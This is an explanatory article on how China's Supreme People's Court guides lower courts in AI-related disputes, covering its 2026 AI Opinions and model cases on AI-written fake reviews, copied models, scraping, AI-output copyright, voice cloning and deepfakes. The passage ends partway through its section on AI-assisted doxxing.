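# How China's Supreme People's Court guides lower courts on AI disputes: typical cases, annual reports and the 2026 opinions

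## How the court guides judges without binding precedent

The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, decides cases and directs how lower courts apply the law. China has no general statute on artificial intelligence, so a judge who hears a dispute over a cloned voice or a scraped database has to apply laws written for other purposes, such as the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The SPC tells judges how to apply those laws to AI through model cases, yearly reports on intellectual property, and policy documents. The most important policy document is the Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law (法发〔2026〕10号, the "AI Opinions"), a set of 24 articles that the court issued on 7 September 2026.

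A judgment in China does not bind later courts the way an English or American precedent does. Chinese law is based on written codes, which Hu and Yu (胡 and 于, 2008), in *案例指导制度若干重大疑难争议问题研究*, trace to German and Japanese models in the last years of the empire and to Soviet models after 1949. They also note that the dynasties had always used decided cases to fill gaps in their codes, and that the SPC was already drawing lessons from local courts' typical cases in May and June 1953.

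The practical reason the Supreme People's Court (SPC) publishes model cases is that it hears too few cases to make the law uniform through appeals. According to its work report to the national legislature (Supreme People's Court, 2026), courts across the country took in 37.486 million trial and enforcement matters in 2025. The SPC itself took in 29,154, fewer than one in a thousand. Most cases end far below it because China has four levels of court but allows only one ordinary appeal, so a dispute that starts in a district court normally ends in the intermediate court above. In *중국 지도성안례의 지도력에 관한 연구*, a doctoral thesis from Seoul, Kim (김, 2021) lists this structure, local protectionism and the uneven quality of judges as the problems that led the SPC to set up a formal system of case guidance.

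### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

| Instrument | Who approves it | What a judge must do with it | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial interpretation (司法解释) | The SPC's judicial committee, in full session | Follow it; may cite it as the basis of a judgment | Slow; 15 in 2025 |
| Guiding case (指导性案例) | The SPC's judicial committee | Refer to it in similar cases | Slow; 20 in 2025 |
| Policy document, often titled "opinions" (意见) | Varies; the judicial committee approved the AI Opinions | Follow it in practice; may reason from it, but not cite it as the legal basis | Slower than a typical case |
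| Reference case (参考案例) | SPC reviewers, for entry in a national database | Search for it and consider it | 5,216 in the database on 23 December 2025 |
| Typical case (典型案例) | The SPC division or office that edits it | No formal duty | Fast; 641 in 2025, in 101 groups |
| Answer on the Court Answers Platform (法答网) | The judges who answer | No formal duty | Continuous; more than 890,000 answers, most of them not public |

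The 2025 figures for interpretations, guiding cases and typical cases come from Zhu's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, a commentary edited by Susan Finder, who has followed the court for many years. The order of the three kinds of case follows *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, on Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor. Where policy documents and Court Answers belong in that order is more a matter of judgement, since they are not cases.

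Judicial interpretations come closest to legislation. Only the SPC may issue them for the courts, and the Organic Law of the People's Courts requires each one to be passed by the full judicial committee, the SPC's highest adjudicating body.

Guiding cases have a firmer footing than any other kind of case. Under Article 1 of the rules that the Supreme People's Court (2010) adopted on 26 November 2010, only the SPC may select and issue them. According to *中国裁判事例研究（７）*, by Tajimi, Mitarai and Cai (但見, 御手洗 and 蔡), a lower court recommends a case to the high court of its province, which passes it to the SPC. A case-guidance office there reviews the case before it goes to the judicial committee for final approval. Members of the public can also propose a case to the court that decided it. The SPC published only four cases in each of the first four batches, between December 2011 and February 2013,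 and the total had reached 92 by mid-November 2017. In *刑法指导案例裁判要点功能研究*, the criminal lawyer Chen Xingliang (陈兴良) counted 13 criminal cases among those issued by the end of 2017 and thought the coverage very limited.

A judge's duty toward a guiding case depends on the meaning of the phrase 应当参照 ("should refer to"). Guo Feng, a former SPC judge quoted by Supreme People's Court Monitor, calls guiding cases "de facto binding". When the facts and legal issue are similar, he says, the judge should refer to the "main points of the adjudication", a short statement of the rule that the SPC attaches to the case. The article *应当参照* interprets the phrase more loosely. In its reading, "should" creates a duty only once the judge has found the pending case similar to the guiding case, and "refer" leaves the judge free to adjust the outcome for any remaining differences.

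Policy documents have no such formula. The law firm CMS, in *PRC Supreme Court issues Guiding Opinion on using 'Precedents'*, describes SPC guiding opinions as normally binding in practice, although they are not technically law. The lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the SPC issued the AI Opinions as a judicial policy document, not a formal interpretation, so they create no new law and direct courts in applying existing law.

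Reference cases are the newest instrument. The SPC opened the People's Court Case Database, which holds them, in early 2024. The officials who drafted the database's working rules rank reference cases above all other cases except guiding cases. Judges search the database when they handle similar disputes. They can also ask legal questions and receive answers on the Court Answers Platform, an internal system. The SPC wants the platform and the database to work as one product. A judicial interpretation of 30 December 2025 drew on questions that judges had raised on the platform.

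Typical cases have the longest history but the least clearly defined status. The SPC's official Gazette began printing them in 1985, and lawyers generally give the Gazette's cases the most weight. Supreme People's Court Monitor, however, finds no authoritative definition of a typical case and no official hierarchy among them. An SPC division or office picks the judgments, usually from lower courts, shortens them and publishes them in a themed group, sometimes after negotiating the selection with a ministry or prosecutors. In 2025 the court published nearly two groups of typical cases a week, and about 32 typical cases for every guiding case.

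That imbalance is deliberate. Shortly after he took office, SPC President Zhang Jun said that judicial interpretations and normative documents take a long time to write, while a case can address a new social or economic problem quickly and in language that people understand. The steps he described were to find a suitable case in good time, consult the relevant departments before giving judgment according to law, and then publish. Xi Jinping's remark that "one case is better than a dozen documents" gives the policy its political backing.

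### From a district court in Wuxi to the whole country

A case about AI-written product reviews shows the whole process. The claimant, a technology company from Sichuan, sells software that businesses use to track purchases, sales and stock (进销存). Its manager searched for the product by name and found that articles near the top of the results led to a competitor's website.

The competitor combined the root term 进销存 with the names of products on the market, including the claimant's, to make titles such as "Is [product] any good?" and "How do you use [product]?" It used AI tools to produce the titles in bulk and then to write an article for each. The tools produced tens of thousands of articles, according to *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权* (2026), published on the state broadcaster's site, CCTV.com (央视网). The company posted articles on its own site, with links to its software above and below the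 text, and relied on search engines to bring in readers. Li Hao, a judge of the Xinwu District People's Court in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, told the broadcaster that this was like painting your advertisement on every other company's door without asking.

The Xinwu court held that the scheme was unfair competition. *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026), an article by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) that draws on the SPC's text, reports two reasons. The scheme deprived the claimant of traffic and business opportunities, and it disturbed the competitive order by filling the web with junk, which the court called data pollution. The defendant had voluntarily deleted the articles before China's labelling rules for AI content came into force. The court ordered it to pay 3,000 yuan. The judgment took effect at first instance, so no appeal court ruled on the reasoning.

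A 3,000-yuan judgment from a district court would ordinarily interest only the parties, but on 9 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) published one from the Xinwu court in Wuxi as case six in a batch of nine on unfair competition. The SPC gave it a headline worded as a rule: using AI to fabricate reviews of another's product and so draw off traffic is unfair competition. In its introduction, the SPC stressed that the Xinwu court had used the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the broad provision that courts use when no specific prohibition fits. In two other technology cases in the batch, over a web browser and a device for grabbing delivery orders, the courts had used the catch-all provision of the law's article on internet conduct. That article covers interference with another firm's online product. The Wuxi defendant had not interfered with anyone's software,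 which is presumably why the court needed the general clause. The SPC also told judges to use the general clause cautiously, for new kinds of conduct that do serious harm and are clearly blameworthy.

Two days later, *司法“亮剑”，守护统一大市场公平与活力* (2026), in the SPC's newspaper, People's Court Daily (人民法院报), stated the rule in words that a judge could reuse. Under this rule, a business that uses AI to mass-produce and publish fake reviews, and attaches its own products to them to draw traffic, breaches good faith and commercial ethics and improperly diverts someone else's trade.

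A judge in another province would take that sentence as the rule, and would soon find cases it doesn't clearly cover. The word "invented" appears in the headline and the newspaper's version, but not in the SPC's introduction, which mentions only mass-produced reviews of another firm's software. It is also missing from the Xinwu court's reasoning as Yicai reports it, which is based on volume, search placement and links. It is therefore unclear whether the rule covers a competitor that floods search results with accurate AI-written comparisons. There is also no threshold for how many articles count as a flood. The SPC listed the case as a dispute over both trademark infringement and unfair competition, but the published commentary covers only unfair competition.

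The text that Yicai reproduced also omits the sum, referring only to the defendant paying "corresponding" losses; readers learned the figure from broadcasters. Litchi News (荔枝新闻), in *关注！用AI写竞品测评引流被判赔3000* (2026), quoted the judge as saying that the award was small and the warning mattered more. That fairly explains why the SPC wanted the case, but it gives judges elsewhere little help in setting damages.

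### How far lower courts follow

The SPC's most direct way to put a case in front of other judges is to require them to search for it. It issued guiding opinions on similar-case search on 27 July 2020. The Library of Congress reported in *China* (2020) that, from 31 July, courts have had to look for similar earlier cases in certain situations. These include cases going to a court's judicial committee and cases for which clear rules are lacking. Judges search in a fixed order: guiding cases, then the SPC's typical cases (including case six) and its own judgments, then the decisions of the provincial high court, then those of the next court up and the judge's own court. A judge who finds a match at one level may stop there.

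A judge who finds a similar case does not always have to follow it. The lawyers Wang and Sun (王 and 孙), in *对最高人民法院《关于统一法律适用加强类案检索的指导意见（试行）》的解读*, read Article 9 of the 2020 opinions as giving de facto binding force only to guiding cases and leaving all others for reference. The rules on argument in court make a similar distinction. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court follows it and why. If a party relies on a typical case, the judge can respond orally. Zhu and Hong (朱 and 洪, 2024), one of whom works at a district court in Shanghai, argue in *长三角区域司法案件类案检索机制的实践路径* that judges must start a search but need not adopt what they find. They also warn that overly detailed search rules would reduce searching to a formality.

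Appeals add some pressure, since a trial judge has reason to worry that the appeal court has read the same summary. But departing from a typical case is not in itself a ground of appeal. Even for guiding cases the sanction is weak, so Lu Xingfu (陆幸福), in *论背离指导性案例及其限制*, proposes a new right to appeal directly to the SPC when a court departs from one.

The SPC guides judges more diffusely through training. It has been publishing a national series of textbooks for judges, which 413 of its experienced staff helped write and which contains 9,955 practical questions and answers. Senior judges also supervise their colleagues' cases under a review system (阅核) that Zhang Jun has promoted. An experienced judge told Finder that courts have performance indicators for the advice they send to companies and other bodies. This suggests that targets influence what courts do, but it doesn't show that any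 target rewards the use of typical cases.

Lawyers may well do more than any of this to bring the court's guidance before judges. Gu Peidong (顾培东, 2018), in *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应*, described a quiet and widespread growth in the spontaneous use of earlier judgments once courts began to put them online. Litigants on both sides look for cases that help them, and judges facing a new kind of dispute welcome them. The next software company that finds its name in a competitor's AI-written articles will cite case six in court.

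The research on whether judges follow this guidance is thin and partly old. Zhang Qi (张骐) reports in *论类似案件应当类似审判* that 93.7% of judges surveyed in ten pilot courts in Sichuan between September 2011 and March 2012 said they habitually looked for similar cases. The survey also covered 176 cases in which judges had applied an earlier case; 132 of them (75%) went through ordinary procedure and the rest through summary procedure. However, the judges were describing their own habits, their courts had been chosen to test the system, and looking for a case is not the same as citing it. Lu is more pessimistic. Drawing on other scholars' fieldwork, he writes that few judgments refer to guiding cases and that some judges are hostile to them. Some ignore a guiding case, some distinguish it, and some depart from it on the ground that China is not a case-law country. If judges treat guiding cases this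 way despite having a duty to refer to them, they probably follow typical cases even less, although typical cases are far more numerous and more up to date. None of this work deals with AI disputes.

### Objections, and the court's answer

Critics of the system start with what typical cases leave out. The SPC cuts the judgment to about a page, removes the parties' names, and keeps only the facts that support the rule. In case six, the public learned the scale of the operation and the size of the award mainly from television and news sites. A judge would want those facts before deciding that a new case is similar.

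Song Xiao (宋晓, 2011) raises a deeper objection in *判例生成与中国案例指导制度*, that the SPC selects guiding cases by a power that is not judicial. In most legal systems a ruling gains authority because a higher court gave it on appeal, whereas in China a district court's ruling can gain authority because the SPC selected it. Song proposes that the SPC and the provincial high courts build case law from their own judgments. His criticism applies even more strongly to typical cases, which do not even need the judicial committee's approval. The SPC's divisions and offices also have an incentive to publish typical cases, because each group counts as an accomplishment for the division or office that compiled it, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor.

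The SPC also times some batches of typical cases to coincide with publicity campaigns. It released case six during China's Fair Competition Policy Publicity Week, which ran from 7 to 11 September 2026, and its introduction opens with the week's slogan. The previous year's unfair-competition batch came out on 7 September, the eve of the 2025 week, according to the National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). The ten intellectual-property cases of April 2026 were released at the press conference for that field's own publicity week, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Typical Intellectual Property Cases of People's Courts*. The SPC is open about the timing, since typical cases also serve as public legal education. But a batch that has to suit a campaign will favour cases of clear wrongdoing,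 such as the AI-written reviews, over those that raise hard questions.

The court defends typical cases, as Zhang Jun did, on the grounds of speed and plain language, and for AI this defence has some force. A judicial interpretation on AI-written marketing would take a long time to draft and might be out of date by the time it was issued. A typical case commits the SPC to much less. If its rule works well, the SPC may write it into conference minutes that guide the lower courts, and rules from guiding cases and judicial interpretations often end up in legislation. If it works badly, the SPC can leave it out of the next batch without having to repeal anything. This flexibility leaves judges to guess how long the guidance will last and how much of it the SPC meant as law.

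## AI-generated content, models and scraped data

The SPC's guidance on intellectual property is firmest where one company has taken another's model or data. The SPC has endorsed several judgments in such cases, mostly under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. On copyright, the AI Opinions explain how courts should handle claims that an AI system's output copies someone's work. They do not settle whether the output itself can be protected by copyright, or whether developers need permission to train models on protected works.

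### Models and algorithms

The main case on copying a model is number eight in the SPC's unfair-competition batch of September 2025. On 15 June 2020 a company that National Law Review presumes to be Douyin added a filter to its video app that redraws a user's face in manga style in real time. Seven weeks later a competitor launched a "girl manga" filter with very similar results. The first company sued for more than 5 million yuan, alleging that the competitor had copied its model's structure (the design of the neural network) and parameters (the numbers set during training).

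The Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing found unfair competition, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment. The appeal court held that the trained model gave its owner an innovative advantage and income, which together made up a protectable "competitive interest". It then considered whether the competitor could have obtained the model, how closely the two models matched, and whether the competitor had evidence of its own research. The competitor had too little evidence, so the court found it highly probable that the competitor had directly used the original model's structure and parameters. The court considered this unfair because the competitor had avoided the cost of drawing training images and training a model, and had then used the result to draw away the same users.

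The manga judgment was based on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the general clause that the Wuxi court later applied to AI-written reviews. Copyright would have been a poor fit because it protects human expression, while a model's parameters are computed by a training program. Copyright also doesn't protect a drawing style, and the filter produces a different picture for every face. Under the general clause, a court can set authorship aside and ask whether the defendant competed unfairly, but the extent of this protection is uncertain. The judgment concerns direct use of a model's structure and parameters, so it doesn't clearly cover a company that trains its own model on answers from a competitor's model (distillation).

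Trade-secret law gives a developer a more definite right, but only over commercial information that the public does not know, that has commercial value, and that the developer has taken steps to keep confidential. In early 2025 the SPC included one such judgment, (2021)粤03民初3843号, among its typical cases on science and technology. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court had treated a recommendation algorithm, which selects what each user sees, as a trade secret. A company can more easily keep an algorithm secret on its own servers than a filter inside an app on millions of phones, which may be one reason the manga case went ahead under the general clause.

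### When scraping becomes unfair competition

Copyright is also poorly suited to large collections of data. A video platform or review site usually doesn't own the copyright in what its users post, and nobody owns the bare facts in a price list. So when a competitor uses a program to copy such a site's pages in bulk (scraping), the operator tends to sue for unfair competition.

Scraping isn't automatically unfair, but Ye, Zhao and Lu (叶, 赵 and 陆, 2026), in a guide for the law firm Han Kun, give three grounds on which a court may condemn large-scale, unauthorised scraping of public data: it substantially replaces the original platform's service, it damages competition in the market, or it free-rides on another firm's data in breach of good faith. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, also bars a business from using improper means, such as deception or getting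 round technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition.

A court therefore has to look at how the scraper got the data and how it used them. A company that breaks through a login wall and republishes the contents on a competing site clearly risks liability. Scraping to train a model is harder to judge, because a general chatbot may answer some of the questions that used to bring people to a review site, but it does not reproduce the site. A court would need evidence that users had stopped visiting.

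The SPC's best recent illustration of substitution is the "transcoding" case (转码重构), number three in its September 2026 batch. The operator of a website for original novels sued a web browser company. The browser's reading mode rebuilt the novel site's pages and removed the functions for logging in, topping up an account, tipping and subscribing. It added an "AI reading assistant" and steered readers towards the browser company's own paid AI membership. The browser also inserted floating links at the foot of the page, with search terms such as the book's title plus "read the full text free". Those links led to search results that listed, near the top, pirate sites offering the paid chapters for free.

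The Chaoyang court applied the catch-all provision on internet conduct and held that the reading mode went beyond what was needed to make pages comfortable to read, and that it obstructed another firm's online product. The court treated the floating links as a further violation because they diverted users elsewhere. The browser company had to pay 1.1 million yuan, and the judgment took effect at first instance. The novel site owned the copyright in many of the books, but a copyright claim would have missed much of the harm, since removing a subscribe button does not copy anything. Although AI was incidental to the case, the court's reasoning could matter to any AI browser that rebuilds or summarises other companies' pages and sells its own services on top of them.

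Data rights also seem to have received more formal recognition. In August 2025 the SPC reportedly issued guiding cases nos. 262 to 267 on them. The manga and transcoding judgments are only typical cases, and the SPC has not given guiding-case status to its guidance on AI-generated content either.

Chinese courts are concluding more disputes over data, though still very few for the whole country. Each April the SPC gives a public account of the past year's intellectual-property work. At the 2026 press conference, SPC Vice-President Tao Kaiyuan said that courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, up 25.6% (Cao, 2026, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*). That implies about 720 the year before. The category covers data of every kind, so it doesn't measure disputes about AI.

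### What each side must prove under Article 12

Articles 12 to 16 of the AI Opinions deal with intellectual property, and Article 12 covers infringement by AI-generated content. Li Jian (李剑), head of the SPC's intellectual property division (the Third Civil Division), explained the article to reporters on 7 September 2026. Defendants cannot escape liability merely because an AI system produced the content. Each party's responsibility depends on how much control it had and how much care it owed. Courts should weigh the type of service, the nature of the industry, the source of the training data, each party's part in producing the content, the precautions it took and the profit it made.

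Li also mentioned the question of who had "fed" the model its data. On Li's account, if a user tunes an image generator on one cartoonist's drawings and then asks it for more, having supplied the drawings would count against the user, and the company that supplied the generator would have a better defence.

A rights holder who sues a developer or provider has to produce initial evidence that the defendant's AI system generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. Li did not list proof that the work was in the training data, and an outsider could rarely obtain such proof.

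According to Yicai, Article 12 directs the court to order a developer that denies infringement to supply the sources of its training data, records of the training process, an account of how the model operates, and supporting scientific theory. Li described a slightly softer rule, under which developers must provide the theory "when necessary". He justified the burden by saying that AI is complex and opaque and that only the developer can get the evidence. Xiao Youdan (肖尤丹), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that this was the article's biggest breakthrough, because it lets courts see inside the "black box". By contrast, Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) had reported that China had no mature, uniform system for disclosing training data in litigation and that courts relied on case-by-case orders to preserve or collect evidence.

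A developer that discloses its training records has a strong answer to a claim of copying if they show that the work was never in the training data. But if the work was there, the records give the rights holder evidence for a second claim, over the training itself, on which the SPC has taken no position. A developer that withholds its records may do no better. In the manga case, the competitor lost partly because it could not prove its own research. Li Zonghui (李宗辉), a law professor in Nanjing, told the Shanghai Securities News in November 2026 that the source of training data is an important criterion in judging infringement by AI.

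A separate test applies to users, who infringe if they knew or should have known of the earlier work, used AI to generate something substantially similar, and have no defence such as fair use. A user who asks for a famous cartoon character by name plainly knew of it, while one who types a vague description and gets a near-copy of an obscure drawing probably did not know of the drawing.

A regulator may soon support the weight that Article 12 gives to precautions. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration released for comment a draft policy that would require AI companies to take reasonable measures against output that infringes copyright or trade secrets. The technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) reports that a company that has also complied with the law could cite such measures as grounds for reducing or avoiding liability.

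### Open source, patents, contracts and data use

Article 13 gives open-source developers some protection. A court should consider the type of open-source licence, its restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. If a developer offers code modules free of charge and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, the court may find it not liable when someone else uses them to infringe. The drafters reason that such a developer earns nothing from the licence and generally has little control over what users do.

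Chinese AI companies may not yet qualify for the exemption in Article 13. For *最高院出台新规*, the lawyer You Yunting (游云庭, 2026) checked the licences of four leading Chinese open models (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B) and found standard disclaimers but no explanation of functions or risks. His conclusion may be too harsh, because developers often describe a model's limits in a separate technical report, and Article 13 doesn't specify where the explanation must appear. More basically, it is unclear whether a complete set of model weights counts as one of the "code modules" (代码模块) that the exemption covers.

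Under Article 14, an AI-related invention is eligible for a patent if it uses technical means that follow the laws of nature to solve a technical problem and achieve a technical effect. The article excludes inventions that break the law, offend public morals, harm the public interest or lack any substantive human contribution. The application must describe the invention well enough for an ordinary specialist to carry it out. A person who uses AI is the inventor if they made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. Article 15 covers the performance of technology contracts, and Article 16 covers the use of data.

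### Can AI output have copyright?

The SPC has decided when a person who uses AI is an inventor, but not when they are an author. The leading judgment on authorship is still *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in November 2023. Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and posted it online. Liu used it, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem. The court held that the picture was a work and that Li was its author, because Li had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted the results. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), the principle is that selecting, arranging and repeatedly refining prompts can amount to enough human intellectual input.

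Later claimants have often failed for lack of evidence. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the same court rejected a claim because the claimant could not supply complete records of how the content was generated. Two months later the Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai held that unstructured, list-like prompts were mere ideas, which copyright does not protect. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (植德), reports that the Guangzhou Internet Court denied protection to an AI illustration because the claimant had not provided enough evidence of the creative process.

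The Beijing and Guangzhou rulings are compatible with *Li v. Liu*, since a person can in principle be the author of an AI image and still fail to prove it. The Huangpu ruling slightly narrows the principle itself by excluding some prompts, however well documented. According to Li and colleagues, a claim is weaker if the claimant cannot reproduce the output from the same prompts. This can be hard to do because image generators usually start from random noise, so the same prompts give a different picture unless the user has also kept the random starting value and the settings. An artist who spent days on an image but saved only the final file could therefore have a weaker claim than someone who spent ten minutes and kept a log.

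The SPC's AI Opinions do not adopt the reasoning of either line of cases. The Beijing Internet Court publishes its own typical cases, including eight on AI in September 2025, but National Law Review cautions that these may carry limited authority unless the SPC also designates them as typical, as it had done with two of the eight. From 1 November 2025, the SPC removed disputes over copyright in works published online from the internet courts' jurisdiction, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* (2025). It wanted those courts to concentrate on new and complex online cases and other local courts to hear the ordinary ones. Judges with less experience of AI images are therefore likely to face the question more often, without an answer from the SPC.

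A commentary by Zhou Jiahai (周加海), Si Yanli (司艳丽) and other drafters, which Yicai summarises, explains why they left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright. They read Article 3 of the Copyright Law as requiring a work to be a human creation, be original and take some form of expression. Scholars and judges disagree on whether AI-generated content can meet those conditions. The drafters add that no country has yet made a rule granting such content copyright. This overlooks Britain's 1988 copyright statute, which named an author for computer-generated works, although Parliament wrote it long before generative AI.

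### Does training on unlicensed works infringe?

Disagreement over training was just as wide. Some people involved in the drafting wanted to treat training as fair use, or as not infringing at all. They compared it to human learning and argued that it doesn't interfere with the normal use of a work and usually doesn't involve reproducing it. They also argued that asking every owner for permission would be extremely expensive, because a model learns from huge numbers of works with scattered owners.

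Opponents replied that a model can sometimes reproduce a work it was trained on or generate content that competes with it. They also argued that training varies too much for a single rule, since it matters whether the purpose is commercial. Finally, they argued that the fair-use provisions of the Copyright Law and its regulations cannot cover training.

That last point is the hardest for supporters of fair use to answer, because it concerns the statute's wording and the AI Opinions can only apply existing law. Ye and colleagues also think a court could well find that the technical process of loading works onto a server, analysing them and storing them infringes the right of reproduction. The cost argument is strong as policy, but it is an argument for legislation. The SPC did refine the rules on fair use when it amended its judicial interpretation on copyright, with effect from 1 September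 2026, six days before the AI Opinions, but LexisNexis' *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* (2026) does not mention AI training in its list of the main changes.

The legal status of AI-generated content and the use of training material remain on the SPC's agenda. Its intellectual property plan for 2026–2030, issued in April 2026, covers both, according to National Law Review. In the meantime, the drafters intend to guide lower courts through reference cases and the Court Answers Platform, and to issue clear rules once the courts have more experience. People's Court Daily reports that the judicial committee fully endorsed this approach. In *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026), a post on Supreme People's Court Monitor, Finder writes that the SPC had not reached internal consensus on the two questions.

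The plan helps judges more than authors and developers. Most Court Answers are not public, so the parties to a dispute over AI training may not know what the SPC has told judges until a court applies it in a judgment.

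## Deepfakes, cloned voices and fraud

The SPC had more established law to draw on for cloned faces and voices than for copyright. The Civil Code already gives people rights in their name, likeness, voice, reputation and privacy (personality rights), and lower courts had applied those rights to AI products for several years before the AI Opinions. Their best-known judgment concerns a voice actor.

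### The voice actor's case

A cultural media company hired Yin, a voice actor, to make a sound recording, and held the copyright in it. The company later gave her audio to a software company under a data agreement. The software company used AI to turn one of her recordings into a text-to-speech product that could read any text aloud in her voice. It sold the product on another firm's cloud platform. A reseller ordered the product for another platform's operator, which connected to it through a programming interface without modifying it. Yin found out when works that used her voice spread across several well-known apps, and she traced the sound back to that operator's platform.

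She sued all five companies in the Beijing Internet Court, which ruled for her in April 2024. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) calls this the country's first case of infringement by an AI-generated voice.

The media company and the software company argued that they had permission. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, the court found that the media company's copyright in the recording did not include a right to let others use Yin's voice in AI. Only Yin could agree to that, and neither company had obtained her informed consent.

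The court still had to decide whether the synthetic voice counted as Yin's. It reasoned that a person's voice is distinctive and stable enough to identify the speaker. An AI voice is therefore recognisable if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with the person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. The judges compared the product with Yin's own voice and found the two highly consistent, which was hard to dispute because the software company had used only her voice to make it.

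The media company and the software company had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan, according to WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency. The court based the sum on the infringement, the market value of similar products and the number of plays. The software company and the platform operator had to apologise in writing. The operator, the cloud platform and the reseller owed no money because they were not at fault. None of the parties appealed.

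### Which Beijing cases the SPC adopted

Yin's case is the second of eight AI cases that the Beijing Internet Court published on 10 September 2025. The SPC had already included it in two batches of typical cases, one for the fifth anniversary of the Civil Code and one of six cases released on 12 June 2025. China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Typical Cases on AI Voice, Face-Swapping & Cyberbullying* (2025) summarises the June batch.

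The other case with the SPC's backing is number eight, on creating a person's virtual image without permission. It matches a judgment in a batch of nine personality-rights cases that the SPC released on 11 April 2022, as Yu (2022) reports in *SPC Releases Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights*. Xu Wei (徐伟, 2025), a law scholar in Shanghai, calls it the "AI companion" case in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*. Users of an app had uploaded pictures and text to build a virtual version of a real person. The court held the app's maker liable even though it had uploaded none of this material. As China Justice Observer explains, the app's design and algorithms encouraged and organised the uploads, and its core functions depended on them, so the maker was no longer a neutral technical service but a provider of content. It had infringed the person's rights in name and likeness, and the general right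 of personality, which protects dignity and freedom more broadly. The SPC endorsed this reasoning before ChatGPT existed, and it closely fits today's companion apps.

The remaining six cases carry only the Beijing court's authority, so judges in other provinces have no duty to search for them. They include a ruling that a digital avatar can be an artistic work, a claim against a platform that hid a user's 200-word post as unlabelled AI text without adequately explaining why, and *Li v. Liu*.

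In another of the six cases, a deepfake claim failed on likeness but succeeded on misuse of personal information. Liao makes short videos in an ancient Chinese style. A company turned them into face-swapping templates and charged users for access. The templates kept Liao's make-up, hairstyle, clothes, movements, lighting and camera work, but showed somebody else's face. The court found no infringement of likeness, because viewers would recognise the other person. But the software had to collect and analyse Liao's face to replace it, and the company had no consent for that. The court ordered the company to apologise in writing and pay compensation for emotional distress.

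In the SPC's own face-swapping case, from the June 2025 batch, the court reached the opposite result on likeness. It found that a software company had infringed the likeness of a claimant called Peng by using Peng's portrait to develop a face-swapping app. This is probably the dispute that the Chongqing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court decided on 19 May 2023 and that WIPO (2025) included in the materials for a judges' forum. The SPC has therefore endorsed a likeness claim against a face-swapping app, but not the Beijing court's alternative for someone whose face the app removes.

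### Article 4 as a general rule

Article 4 of the AI Opinions turns these holdings into rules for every court. People can sue over their likeness if someone, without their consent, uses AI to process their name or image, generates a recognisable digital figure of them, and uses or publishes it. They can sue over their voice if someone uses it as training material without consent and generates a recognisable imitation. The SPC took the features that make a voice recognisable (timbre, intonation and pronunciation style) from the reasoning in Yin's case.

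The likeness rule in Article 4 requires the defendant to have used or published the figure, while the voice rule requires only that the voice exists. A man who makes a sexual fake of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop has therefore not clearly broken the likeness rule. The colleague would do better to rely on Article 1019 of the Civil Code, which forbids making, using or publishing a person's likeness without consent.

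Article 4 sets a looser test than Yin's case for who must recognise the voice. The Beijing court asked whether the public or people in the field would recognise it, a test that suits a professional. Article 4 requires only that the voice make the person identifiable. That wording leaves room for a shop assistant to sue if her parents would know her voice on the telephone, even though few strangers would.

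The voice rule covers a company that trains a system on someone's voice, but not one that hires a soundalike and trains on that person's voice. Yin's case doesn't extend the rule to soundalikes, because the software company had used a recording of her own voice.

Article 4 goes further on reputation than either of the Beijing cases that the SPC adopted. Anyone who shows a recognisable digital double misbehaving or lying is liable for defamation if this lowers the standing of the person copied "or others". If a fake of a company's founder accuses a supplier of cheating, the supplier also has a claim. Shen Weixing (申卫星), who heads an institute on AI and the rule of law at Tsinghua University, drew attention to these third parties when explaining the rules on state television. He summarised the rule on digital humans as allowing people to use them, but only with authorisation.

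People's Court Daily reports that the judicial committee asked the drafters, late in the process, to extend Article 4 to dead people whom AI has "resurrected". Close relatives can now sue if someone makes or uses an unauthorised digital image of a dead person and so harms that person's name, likeness or reputation. The right to sue comes from Article 994 of the Civil Code, which gives it first to the spouse, children and parents. Article 4 doesn't specify which of them can authorise a replica. If a widow commissions a talking image of her husband and his parents object, a court will have to decide whose permission counts. The clause mentions digital images but not cloned voices, although its list of protected interests is open-ended.

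### Doxxing with AI

Article 5 covers the use of AI for doxxing, which Chinese internet users call "opening the box" (开盒). Someone infringes a person's privacy if, in order to pry, they use AI to track and analyse that person's public information, such as phone numbers and social media accounts, and obtain private information from it. Leaking the results or using them to harass the person is also an infringement.

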